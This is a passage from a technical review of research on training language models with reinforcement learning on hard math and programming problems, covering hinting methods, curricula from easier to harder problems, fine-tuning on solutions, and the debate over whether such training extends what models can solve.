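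Preventing hints from giving the answer away is difficult, even with a rule against it. HiLL rejects any hint that reveals the final answer. Another of the paper's examples asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. Xia and colleagues present the hint as conceptual, but it gives the result as "just above 25", when the answer is exactly 25.

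### Adjusting how much the model sees

As the model improves, a hint that used to produce mixed groups may start to produce groups in which every rollout succeeds. In QuestA, Li and colleagues deal with this by training first with 50% of each solution in the prompt until the model stops improving, then with 25%. Before each stage, they have the model attempt each hinted problem eight times and keep the problems it solves at most four times.

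After reinforcement learning with partial solutions, the single-attempt success rate of Nemotron-1.5B, a small model that already reasoned well, rose from 61.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024, from 49.5% to 62.3% on AIME 2025 and from 31.6% to 41.7% on HMMT 2025. These figures compare the model before and after training, so the gains include whatever plain reinforcement learning would have achieved. In a separate comparison, training on hard problems was much faster with partial solutions than without them.

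QuestA's hints can reveal much of the solution. One example problem gives an equation involving repeated applications of a function f on the positive integers and asks for all possible values of f(1000). The hint is that f leaves every odd number unchanged and either leaves an even number unchanged or swaps it with another even number. The model only has to conclude that f(1000) can be any even positive integer.

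Some methods choose the length of the hint to reach a target pass rate. In SEELE, the method that Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, the target is 50%. The model makes its 32 attempts at each problem in four rounds of eight. On the first visit, the first round shows almost the whole solution. After each round, the training program fits a curve to the results so far:

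success rate = b + (1 − b)/(1 + e^(−k(s + μ)))

Here s is the share of the solution in the prompt, b is the chance of guessing correctly, k sets how steeply success rises with more help, and μ reflects how capable the model is on this problem. Examiners use the same kind of curve to model how a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on ability. The program calculates from the curve the share that should give a 50% success rate and uses it in the next round. By the third and fourth rounds, the actual rate was close to 50%.

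As with the filters described earlier, the argument for a 50% pass rate is that p(1 − p) peaks there. But here p is the pass rate with the hint. Beliaev points out that if a model is given a nearly complete solution and finishes it correctly half the time, it practises only the last part. A method can therefore hold the pass rate at 50% throughout training without teaching the model how to begin a solution.

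Beliaev's own method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, also aims for a 50% success rate but removes the hints before training ends. It adjusts one number, the share of the solution it reveals for a typical problem. Every ten steps, it lowers the share if more than half of recent attempts succeeded and raises it if fewer did. It reveals up to 15 percentage points more for harder problems and up to 15 points less for easier ones. In the last fifth of the run, a falling limit lowers the share to zero for every problem.

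In Beliaev's experiments, targets between 37.5% and 62.5% worked about equally well. The full method, which withdraws hints at the end of training, reached 48.2% accuracy on held-out problems. A model that trained with hints to the end reached 44.8%, so it transferred most of what it had learned.

AdaBack adjusts the hint separately for each problem. As Zhu and Han describe it, the method keeps a lower and an upper limit on the number of solution steps to show, and picks a number between them at random. If the model then solves the problem, AdaBack reduces the upper limit to that number and resets the lower limit to zero. If the model fails, AdaBack raises the lower limit. They found that on very hard problems the limits tended to settle where the model still got some help. After 800 of 1,200 training steps, about 40% of prompts had no hint, and this share then stopped rising.

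Their alternative, Monotone Frontier Curriculum, lets the amount of help fall but never rise. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. Set the limit to the full number of steps in the solution.
2. At each visit, pick a number of steps at random between zero and the limit, and put that many in the prompt.
3. Have the model write eight complete solutions and apply the usual GRPO update.
4. If at least half of them are correct, lower the limit to the number of steps shown. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

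For a solution with ten steps, the chance of showing no steps on the first visit is 1 in 11. If the program shows six steps and five of the eight attempts succeed, the limit falls to six and the chance of an unhinted visit rises to 1 in 7. If the next visit shows two steps and only one attempt succeeds, the limit stays at six, but the model still learns from the mix of successes and failures. Once the model solves the problem without a hint in at least half of its attempts, it never sees a hint for that problem again. The drawback is that the model can reach this threshold by luck. A problem with a 25% pass rate will produce four or more successes in eight attempts about 11% of the time, and the method can't restore the hints afterwards.

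Three papers compare adjusted hints with simpler uses of hints. The table gives average success rates in percent. Each method has its own tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable:

| Method | Starting model | Plain GRPO | Hints without adjustment | Adjusted hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEELE | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.2 | 31.7 | 34.2 |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | 30.1 | 36.2 | 48.2 |
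| Monotone Frontier Curriculum | Qwen3-1.7B | 44.3 | 45.2 | 47.3 |

In SEELE, the hints without adjustment use the best of four fixed lengths. In AdaPrefix-GRPO, they use a fixed set of lengths for each problem, and in Monotone Frontier Curriculum, they use an even mixture of five lengths. AdaBack scored 45.8% on the last set of tests.

The papers' results differ on how much adjusting the hint length matters. For SEELE, a well-chosen fixed length gave three quarters of the improvement over plain GRPO, although the shortest length gave none. For AdaPrefix-GRPO, fixed lengths gave only a third of the improvement. SEELE also trains the model, with a very small weight, to write the hint itself, so its results don't come from hints alone. Beliaev hasn't released the training code or the detailed data, so the largest gain in the table is the hardest to check.

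Beliaev gave both methods the same training compute, not counting the compute used to set the initial hint lengths. Because hinted rollouts are shorter, AdaPrefix-GRPO went through the problems about 2.1 times while plain GRPO went through them once. A comparison at equal step counts also strongly favoured AdaPrefix-GRPO. On problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, the model trained with AdaPrefix-GRPO had an average pass rate of about 17% without hints and solved about 22% of them within 16 attempts. It therefore learned about a fifth of these problems fairly reliably and made little progress on the rest. Beliaev gives no figure for plain GRPO on the same problems.

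Zhu and Han emphasize that their method used only 128 problems, while plain GRPO used 2,000. But both trained for 1,200 steps, so each of the 128 problems came up about 16 times as often. They also didn't run plain GRPO on just those 128 problems. Qu and colleagues found that plain training on a small set of hard problems can work quite well, so some of the gain may come from the choice of problems.

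### Training on the solutions themselves

A developer who has solutions could also train the model to imitate them. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on full human solutions to their 256 hard problems, its single-attempt success rate on those problems rose from 0.57% to 2.0%, far below the 13.55% that plain reinforcement learning achieved. The fine-tuning also damaged the model's existing abilities. Its success rate on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%.

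A second version kept only the opening that POPE would have used as a hint, followed by a successful continuation that the model had written. This gave 5.1% on the hard problems and 38.1% on AIME 2025. Starting reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model instead of the original made almost no additional hard problems solvable.

Qu and colleagues blame the difference between human writing and the model's own way of reasoning. When they fine-tuned long enough to fit the solutions closely, the model memorized them and its later attempts varied too little. When they stopped early, its writing matched neither the human solutions nor its original style. They also tried LUFFY, a method that adds a ready-made solution to the group as if it were one of the model's rollouts, but couldn't get it to train stably on human solutions. In results that Xia and colleagues cite, LUFFY with solutions from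 DeepSeek-R1 lowered the average score of Llama-3.2-3B from 17.8% to 14.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with LUFFY than with plain GRPO.

Fine-tuning worked better when the model wrote the whole solution. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 4,428 olympiad-level problems and started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, as Qu and colleagues did. For each problem that the model solved in fewer than a quarter of 16 attempts, they put part of a human solution in the prompt and had the model reason through the problem from the beginning. They fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions this produced and on correct solutions it had found without help, then ran reinforcement learning with 64 rollouts per problem.

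The fine-tuned model learned faster during reinforcement learning than the original model and reached higher accuracy on all three competition benchmarks. Fine-tuning only on solutions that the model had found without help also sped up early learning, but the final results were worse. On BeyondAIME, the hardest benchmark, they were below those of plain reinforcement learning.

Like Qu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues got poor results from fine-tuning directly on the human solutions. The two papers disagree on fine-tuning with partial solutions, and the most likely reason is who wrote the text. The model still had to imitate a human opening in Qu and colleagues' second version, while it imitated only its own writing in Wu and colleagues' method. But Wu and colleagues also used more problems and larger groups, and they measured success on competitions instead of on the training problems, so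 the results aren't directly comparable.

The model writes a solution with the hint in its prompt, then trains on that solution with the hint removed. The update directly raises the probability of solving the original problem, so the method doesn't rely on transfer from hinted to unhinted prompts. However, the solution may use an idea from the hint without any reasoning that leads up to it. The model could then learn to state the right idea on that problem without learning how to find such ideas on others.

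Imitation hurts less when the starting model is weaker. On the six mathematics tests in the SEELE paper, fine-tuning on solutions from DeepSeek-V3 raised the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 18.5% to 25.8%, slightly more than GRPO did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 50.4% with fine-tuning and 55.7% with GRPO. Zhu and Han fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on full solutions to their 128 problems, and its average rose from 36.8% to 39.8%. Qu and colleagues' model already solved almost half of the AIME problems with long, self-correcting reasoning, so training it to copy short human solutions could do more harm.

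The quality of the solutions used for training matters even when they answer the same questions. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct answers, which raised its accuracy on the training questions by more than ten points but its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead used correct answers from the version trained with reinforcement learning, test accuracy rose to 74.2%, almost equal to that version's 74.8%.

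Distillation means fine-tuning a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kim and colleagues studied when distillation lets a model solve new problems, as well as making the model more reliable on those it could already solve. They compared a model that DeepSeek had distilled from about 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 responses with one they trained themselves. For theirs, they used only a teacher's responses to questions that the starting model could already answer at least occasionally. Both models became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's could solve meaningfully more problems when given many attempts. The other model got better at easier questions but worse at the hardest ones, much as models do after reinforcement learning.

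Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the range of solvable problems only when it adds new knowledge, not just new patterns of reasoning. Their experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the two. DeepSeek's training set was probably much larger as well as broader, and the second model was never trained on a solution to a problem its starting model couldn't solve. A fairer test would use equally large sets of responses that differ only in whether the starting model could already solve the problems.

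If they are right, fine-tuning must have failed in Qu and colleagues' experiment for another reason, because human solutions to problems that the model had failed 128 times surely contained something new. The model couldn't absorb that knowledge in that form without losing its own way of reasoning. Hints, like Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning, let the model use outside knowledge while writing in its own style. Both methods also give the model information that plain reinforcement learning doesn't have, so beating plain GRPO doesn't show that they use the same resources better.

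### Where the hints come from

All of these methods need something beyond a problem and a verifier. Wu and colleagues' method and POPE rely on human solutions, which exist for most competition problems but not for many other tasks. Zhu and Han's method, QuestA, AdaPrefix-GRPO and SEELE use solutions from DeepSeek's models, so a developer needs access to a model that can already solve the problems. Zhu and Han had to drop the 11 problems that their stronger model failed to solve. NuRL needs the least, since the model writes its own advice from the correct answer, but it only works if the model can explain an answer it couldn't find.

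A hint can fail even when a solution is available. Qu and colleagues expect that on some problems the model lacks knowledge that a short opening of the solution can't supply, and that developers may have to train on the solution itself. For AdaPrefix-GRPO, Beliaev found that a longer opening lowered the success rate in about 6% of comparisons, mostly when the solution used an approach that the model wouldn't have used.

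## Curricula from easier to harder problems

A curriculum adds easier problems to training, in a deliberate order or mixture, and leaves the hard problem unchanged, whereas a hint gives away part of the hard problem's solution. If the easier problems need some of the same steps, training on them makes those steps more reliable, and the model may start to solve the hard problem occasionally. Once it does, some groups of attempts at the hard problem will contain both correct and incorrect answers.

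Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, independently of the others. It solves the problem with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, so a group of eight attempts rarely contains a success. A two-step problem of the same kind has a pass rate of 25%, so a group of eight contains both successes and failures about 90% of the time. If training on two-step problems raises the probability of getting each step right to 0.9, the pass rate on the ten-step problem rises to about 35%, even if the model has never solved it before.

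This example assumes that both problems need the same kind of step and that the steps are no harder in a longer problem. Curricula tend to fail when one of these assumptions is badly wrong.

### Why the gap between lengths matters

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues analyze a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The model must follow a chain of L instructions, each of which changes the current state, and it earns a reward only if the final state is right. It already knows how to carry out any single instruction but must learn where in the prompt to find the one it needs at each step.

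Rewarding only the right final state is provably enough to teach short chains, up to a length C that depends on how strongly the model learned the single steps. For chains more than twice that long, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small in the length. The untrained model sometimes reaches the right final state by luck, but almost never by following the instructions, so rewarding those attempts teaches it very little. Supervised training avoids this problem because it gives feedback on every intermediate state.

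When the training set mixes several lengths, the gradient from chains of length L is roughly proportional to

s^L × (1 − s)

where s is approximately the probability of getting one step right. The factor s^L keeps long chains from contributing until the steps are reliable. The factor 1 − s makes a chain's contribution fade as its steps become nearly perfect. At s = 0.9, a chain of five steps contributes over 100 times as much as a chain of 50.

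In this model, s is also lower for longer chains, because attention is split among more wrong instructions. Suppose the model gives the right instruction a weight of 50 and every other instruction a weight of 1. The right one then gets 93% of the attention in a chain of five, 78% in a chain of 15 and 9% in a chain of 500. To reach 50% in the chain of 500, the weight has to rise to about 500. At that weight, the right instruction gets 99% of the attention in the chain of five, so the model makes hardly any mistakes on that chain and learns very little from it. The model still makes mistakes on chains of intermediate length, so training on them keeps raising the weight.

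The theory therefore predicts long plateaus when neighbouring lengths are far apart. With very large gaps, the time between mastering one length and reaching a 1% success rate on the next grows like d^(C − 1), where d is the number of possible states. If each length is a modest multiple R of the one before, the time grows at most like d^(CR/(C + R) − 1), leaving aside factors common to both cases. With C = 6 and R = 2, the exponent falls from 5 to 0.5. In both cases, the model masters a new length quickly once its success rate reaches 1%. The paper calls this an implicit curriculum because nobody has to schedule the lengths.

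In a small experiment, a model trained on chains of a single length learned when the chains had five steps, but made almost no progress when they had 15 or 45. When the training mixed chains of 5, 15 and 45 steps, progress on each length led to progress on the next. With a mixture of 5 and 35 steps, success on the longer chains stayed near zero.

Huang and colleagues point out that their problems vary only in length. A hard mathematics problem may also need a skill that no easier problem in the training set uses, or a plan that the model can't build by repeating familiar steps.

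### Multiplying longer numbers

The same paper tests the prediction on language models that multiply pairs of N-digit numbers, with a reward only for the exact answer. Each run used GRPO for 1,000 steps with eight rollouts per problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached over 90% accuracy on three-digit and four-digit numbers within 100 steps when it trained on either length alone, and also improved on neighbouring lengths. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero throughout. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers in separate runs.

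The smaller model got further when it trained on a mix of lengths. With every length from three to nine digits in the mix, its accuracy rose sharply on one length after another, and it made some progress even on nine-digit numbers. With only three, six and nine digits, its accuracy went through a long plateau and stayed at zero on nine-digit numbers, even though these made up a third of the problems instead of a seventh. The intermediate lengths evidently helped more than extra practice on the hardest one.

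The larger model did better with a mixture of 4-, 6- and 10-digit multiplication problems than with a mixture of 4-, 10- and 18-digit problems. This comparison is less informative because the hardest problems also differed, and 18-digit multiplication may have been too hard with any mixture.

In these jumps, the work grows faster than the number of digits. Long multiplication of two N-digit numbers takes N² single-digit products, so going from three digits to four raises the number of products from 9 to 16, and going from three to six raises it to 36.

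### Rare rewards and competing strategies

Curricula often bring little benefit in supervised learning, but they can help a great deal in reinforcement learning. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a simple model in which an agent chooses a number and earns a reward for landing near a target. When the reward is dense, the agent learns from every attempt which direction is better, but when it is sparse, the agent learns almost nothing unless it lands close to the target.

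Suppose the agent starts either two or four target widths away and has to get within a tenth of a width. According to their formulas for learning time, starting four widths away takes about 23% longer than starting two away if the reward is dense, and about 46 times as long if it is sparse. A curriculum that starts the agent closer to success can therefore save a lot of time with a sparse reward but very little with a dense one.

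The second condition is a competing strategy that gives a reasonably high reward. If effort reduces the agent's reward, the agent can avoid this loss by doing nothing. An agent that rarely reaches the target may settle on this strategy, which Vastola and colleagues call "quitting". A useful curriculum makes rewards more frequent and steers the agent away from quitting.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model rarely earns a reward on hard problems because it rarely solves them. Training can also reinforce strategies other than solving the problem. For instance, if training penalizes long answers, a model that always fails a problem scores best by giving a short wrong answer. An easy problem can also teach a shortcut that doesn't work on harder ones.

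### Graph search with no successes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, give an example of such a shortcut. Their task uses star-shaped graphs, in which several branches lead out from a centre. The prompt lists the connections, and the model has to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. In the hard version, there are ten branches with ten nodes each. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which earned no reward on these graphs. Training on the hard graphs alone failed with all four methods they tried:

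- **Dr. GRPO** had only groups of wrong answers to learn from.
- **VinePPO** scores each step by how much it changes the success rate of new attempts that continue from that point. All the continuations failed, so every step scored zero.
- **Progress rewards** work similarly but use a second model to write the continuations. With second models that could solve the task, 50% to 60% of steps got a nonzero score. The model still didn't learn the task, and its answers often turned into repeated characters or words.
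- **Best-of-N training** rewards having at least one success among several attempts, much like pass@k training. It pushed so strongly against wrong answers that the model also began to repeat characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model stopped this but produced no successes.

All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time. The failures therefore seem to come from the lack of initial success, although the trouble with progress rewards shows that some signal is not always enough.

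Prakash and Buvanesh then mixed hard graphs with an equal number of easier ones and trained with Dr. GRPO. Adding graphs with five branches of five nodes let the model solve the hard ones. Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections and never learned to go back and try another branch. In both cases, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and almost none of the hard half.

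To get a capable second model for their progress-reward experiments, Prakash and Buvanesh trained one only on graphs with five branches of five nodes. It solved about 65% of the hard graphs, compared with about 85% for a model trained on the equal mixture. Most of the improvement therefore required no practice on hard graphs, which helps explain why the mixture worked. The method for searching a small graph also worked on a larger one, and once the model had learned that method, it could earn rewards on the hard graphs too.

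The model also learned the hard task from an equal mixture of all four kinds of graph, so the two unhelpful kinds didn't stop it from learning a more general method. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding every easier version available, since developers often can't tell in advance which will help. This is reasonable advice for a task with natural smaller versions, but it depends on the model learning the right method from at least one of them, and each added version leaves fewer rollouts for the rest. The experiments cover one task and one small model, and Prakash and Buvanesh note that fine-tuning on successful solutions also helped on this task.

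### Two curricula of similar difficulty

In DELTA, Sun and colleagues tested whether a curriculum could replace the partial-credit warm-up for the HAS family of Manufactoria puzzles. They first trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. REGEX and COMPR were about equally difficult for four other language models.

The model almost completely mastered HAS with the REGEX curriculum but had a low pass rate on HAS with the COMPR curriculum. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to what the puzzles require. HAS and REGEX factories both have to recognize a pattern of colours, while a COMPR factory treats the colours as the digits of a binary number and checks, for example, whether the number is at least 27. All three families use the same unfamiliar programming language, so knowing the language was not enough to master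 HAS.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison includes only one family of each kind. Matching the average scores of four other models also doesn't guarantee that the two families were equally hard for the model being trained. The result is still a reason not to choose practice problems by pass rate alone. Sun and colleagues add that suitable intermediate families don't always exist, and that a partial-credit warm-up doesn't need them.

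### Moving the range as the model improves

A fixed mixture spends rollouts on the hardest problems long before they can produce a success. An ordered curriculum can delay those problems, but it has to keep track of what the model can currently solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, do this by sampling up to 256 solutions per problem before each round of training. They repeat the sampling with three random seeds and group the problems by the average number of attempts before the first success:

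| Group | Attempts needed for the first success |
|---|---|
| Easy | 1 |
| Medium | 2–8 |
| Hard | 9–32 |
| Frontier | 33–256 |
| Beyond | More than 256 |

The last group lies beyond the model's reach only within this budget, since 256 failures don't rule out a pass rate of about 1%.

Each round has two training stages. The researchers first fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to ten Frontier problems and ten Beyond problems, chosen from the easier end of each group. They then run GRPO on a range of groups that always includes Beyond. If most of the problems are in Beyond, they add easier groups, because otherwise too few sets of rollouts would contain a success. As the model improves, they drop the easier groups.

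Three rounds of training raised the share of test problems the model could solve within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, averaged over five starting models and three mathematics tests. Ordinary RLVR lowered that share by 0.5 points. These results support the recipe as a whole, but they don't show how much the ordering contributed, because the teacher's solutions also gave the model examples of reasoning it might not have found through reinforcement learning, even though each round used only 20 problems.

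### Generating the missing problems

Most problem collections don't contain related problems that increase smoothly in difficulty. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b attempt each of about 78,000 mathematics problems eight times. On roughly 88% of them, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time, and most of these were problems it always solved. Filtering can remove the problems in both groups, but it can't create problems of intermediate difficulty that lead towards the ones the model never solves.

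Lu and colleagues first checked whether an easier problem could help. They took 98 problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts without hitting the token limit, and added a simpler subproblem and its solution to each prompt. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%. Luck can't explain much of this, since only 9.5% of problems yielded a success in the repeat test described earlier.

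Their method builds new training problems in several steps:

1. A stronger model solves the hard problem and breaks it into at most three easier subproblems. It then breaks those down in the same way, up to three levels deep.
2. Weaker models try each problem with its solved subproblems in the prompt. If this doesn't help any of them, the stronger model has to find a different breakdown.
3. The stronger model writes new, harder versions of the smallest subproblems and combines them, level by level, into problems with the same structure as the original.
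4. The model in training attempts each new problem eight times. Lu and colleagues keep the problems it solves one to seven times, provided at least one correct answer finishes within the token limit.

A simpler alternative is to show a strong model the hard problem and its solution and ask for variations. This produced suitable training problems for 43.8% of the hard problems, compared with 74.7% for the full MagicBeanStalk method. Many of the variations were shallow rewrites. In a controlled comparison that started from the same original problems, the average score was 65.3 after training on the originals, 63.9 after training on direct variations, and 69.2 after training on MagicBeanStalk's problems.

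In the main experiment, the method raised gpt-oss-120b's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. Training on the entire original collection added 1.1 points, and training on its best filtered subset added 5.8. Some of the method's gains may come from the model learning to finish sooner, since the method selects problems that the model can complete within the limit, but Lu and colleagues found that the gains persisted with limits of 24,000 and 32,000 tokens.

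*Asking the Right Questions* (2026) reports a manual review of generated easier problems, or "stepping stones", for 100 problems from the BeyondAIME benchmark. For most problems, the stepping stone that helped the model most was a smaller version of the problem or one with simpler constraints. Very few of the most helpful stepping stones taught the key mathematical trick.

MagicBeanStalk depends on stronger models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EvoCoT*, instead have the model write its own easier versions of problems that it failed in all eight attempts. The model sees the correct answer and writes an explanation of it. The method keeps the explanation if the model can recover the answer from it. The model then trains with the full explanation in the prompt, and the training program removes steps from the end until only the problem is left, much like the shrinking hints described earlier.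 The table gives average accuracy in percent on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH:

| Model | GRPO | EvoCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.2 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 68.2 | 89.9 |

The method helped two models considerably and left the other two slightly worse than with GRPO. One possible reason is that weaker models write poor explanations of answers they couldn't find. R1-Qwen-1.5B imitates DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, and the test cut off answers at 8,192 tokens, so its large gain may also come partly from learning to finish within that limit.

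Another approach is to train a teacher model to write practice problems and reward it for how useful they are. Usefulness is hard to measure. If the teacher gets a reward whenever the student solves about half of its attempts, it might keep producing graphs with two branches, which teach the wrong method. Rewarding the teacher for the student's improvement on the hard problems avoids this, but then the teacher's reward is sparse too. It gets no reward until one of its sets of practice problems leads to the student's first success on a hard problem, and testing each set requires training the student on it.

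### Training on variants of one problem

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, applies the same idea to one target problem at a time. It combines a neural network that suggests proof steps with a search through many possible proofs (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). If a long search fails, a generator writes variants of the problem, such as simplifications and generalizations, and AlphaProof runs reinforcement learning on them to adapt to the original problem.

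One of the main difficulties in generating ordinary mathematics problems for training is getting the right answers, because a stronger model used to supply them may make mistakes. Lean removes this difficulty because it can check any proof without an answer key. AlphaProof can also learn from disproving a false statement as well as from proving a true one.

The table gives the percentage of problems it solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (leaving out geometry) and from the Putnam university competition. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips:

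| Method | Computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of that problem. It did not solve either combinatorics problem.

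Training on variants let the system solve problems that it didn't solve with a 12-hour search. The largest training runs used 1,000 times as much computing as that search, so the results don't show how much better training is than searching for longer. Going from two minutes of search to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems and 11.5 on Putnam. At the same rate per tenfold increase, another factor of 1,000 would add about 12 and 13 points, compared with the 14.6 and 16.7 that training on variants added. The advantage of training is modest if longer searches would have kept adding points at that rate, and larger if their gains would have levelled off.

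### When easier problems help

These gains seem to conflict with Qu and colleagues' finding that adding easy problems lowered the pass rate on hard ones. One difference is that in the multiplication experiments and the graph experiments that succeeded, the easier problems were smaller versions of the hard ones and needed many of the same steps. Qu and colleagues chose their easy problems mainly by pass rate, from a general collection of mathematics problems.

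The starting pass rate matters too. The model could already learn directly from Qu and colleagues' hard problems, so each rollout used on an easy problem left one fewer for the hard ones. On the hard graphs, the model would have learned nothing from extra rollouts at first, so moving half of the rollouts to easier graphs sacrificed almost no learning and made the first successes possible.

The experiments also measure different things. Lu and colleagues' main results are on new problems, where Qu and colleagues' easy problems helped too.

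Developers can check whether a set of easier problems helps before starting a long run. They can train on it briefly, then sample the hard problems many times to see whether the pass rate has risen. For the graphs, this check would have distinguished the helpful easy versions from the two unhelpful ones, even though the model learned to solve all three. The check needs enough samples to detect a small change.

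## Whether training extends what the model can solve

Partial credit, hints and easier practice problems all help a model towards its first success on a hard problem. If plain RLVR can't get there without such help, it has a ceiling. The argument for a ceiling runs as follows:

1. An update teaches the model to solve a problem only if at least one rollout on that problem is correct.
2. On some problems, the starting model never writes a correct rollout.
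3. Training therefore can't teach the model to solve those problems.

The argument also needs an unstated assumption, that a problem's pass rate rises only through updates on that same problem.

### Updates without a success

Under GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, the model learns from a group of attempts only if at least one succeeds. Partial credit removes this requirement because it distinguishes between failures. In DELTA, a run that began with partial credit took the model from solving no puzzles to solving nearly all of them. A right-or-wrong reward can also train the model without a success if each failure is scored as −1 and the group mean isn't subtracted, because the update then makes every sampled failure less likely.

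*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* describes a test of such updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with eight rollouts per problem. One version of the model trained only on problems whose eight rollouts had all failed, so it learned from failures alone. On two benchmarks, it solved more problems within 256 attempts than the starting model. Training only on problems with more successful rollouts tended to lower the number solved, and the drop grew with the number of successful rollouts.

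This is better evidence for learning from failures than the benchmark averages described earlier, though many of the problems the model failed eight times were probably not impossible for it.

### What "never" means

A language model gives every possible token some probability, so every correct solution has a probability above zero. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would spell out a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. In practice, "never" means "not in k attempts", and even 1,024 failures in a row are compatible with a pass rate of 0.3%.

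The sampling settings also affect which problems a model can solve. Many pass@k comparisons use a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach 95% of the probability. If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, the model never samples the second under these settings. Training often uses less restrictive settings, so a model may occasionally solve a problem in training that it could never solve in the evaluation.

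Some problems are out of reach, such as naming a random 20-digit number that the model has never seen and can't work out from the question. Practice on other problems doesn't help, and at a billion guesses a second, finding the number would take about 3,000 years. But in mathematics and programming, the answer follows from the question, so the model can learn the necessary steps from other problems.

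### Success on other problems

A model's pass rate on a problem can rise without updates on that problem, as happens whenever training improves the model on held-out problems. In the graph experiments described earlier, a model trained only on smaller graphs later solved about 65% of the hard ones, none of which it had solved before.

Gains on the training problems don't always carry over to other problems, though. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems, and its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%. The model's results on 293 other hard problems and on a held-out set didn't change.

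The word "ceiling" can therefore refer to three different limits. An absolute limit would remain with any training method and any amount of compute, so no finite number of failed attempts can prove that one exists. A budget limit applies to a given number of attempts, training steps or tokens per answer, and a larger budget would remove it. In the puzzle world, for example, the number of successful groups set a budget limit that longer training overcame. A recipe limit comes from choices such as the algorithm, the group size or the mixture of problems, so a different recipe could get further on the same budget.

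### Starting models that overtake trained ones

The dispute began in April 2025, when Yue and colleagues compared pass@k before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with trained versions that other groups had released. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them on every test. On Minerva, the 32B starting model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The same reversal occurred in programming and visual reasoning.

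Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the starting models assigned to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that the starting models could already write these solutions and that training only made them more frequent. On this view, a trained model can solve only the problems that its starting model could already solve.

However, they make this claim only about current methods, and they suggest that larger-scale training or multi-turn interaction with an environment might go further. In the terms above, that is a limit of the recipe or budget. A crossover also shows only a net loss. If training makes 10 problems solvable and 20 others unsolvable, the curve falls by 10 problems and doesn't show the gains.

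### Lucky answers and longer training

A common objection to these comparisons is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A starting model that varies its answers more would benefit more from luck than a trained model that keeps repeating the same answer.

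Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems with pass rates below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, leaving out one unclear case, five of six did. Luck can't explain most of those successes, but the check covers few problems from the hardest competitions, where checking matters most.

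Programming avoids much of the difficulty, since a guessed program is very unlikely to pass every test. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used about 49,000 mathematics problems and 8,520 programming problems, mostly in separate stages, and raised the token limit from 8,000 to 32,000 during training. On LiveCodeBench V6, the trained 7B model scored about ten points higher than its starting model at every number of attempts from one to 1,024.

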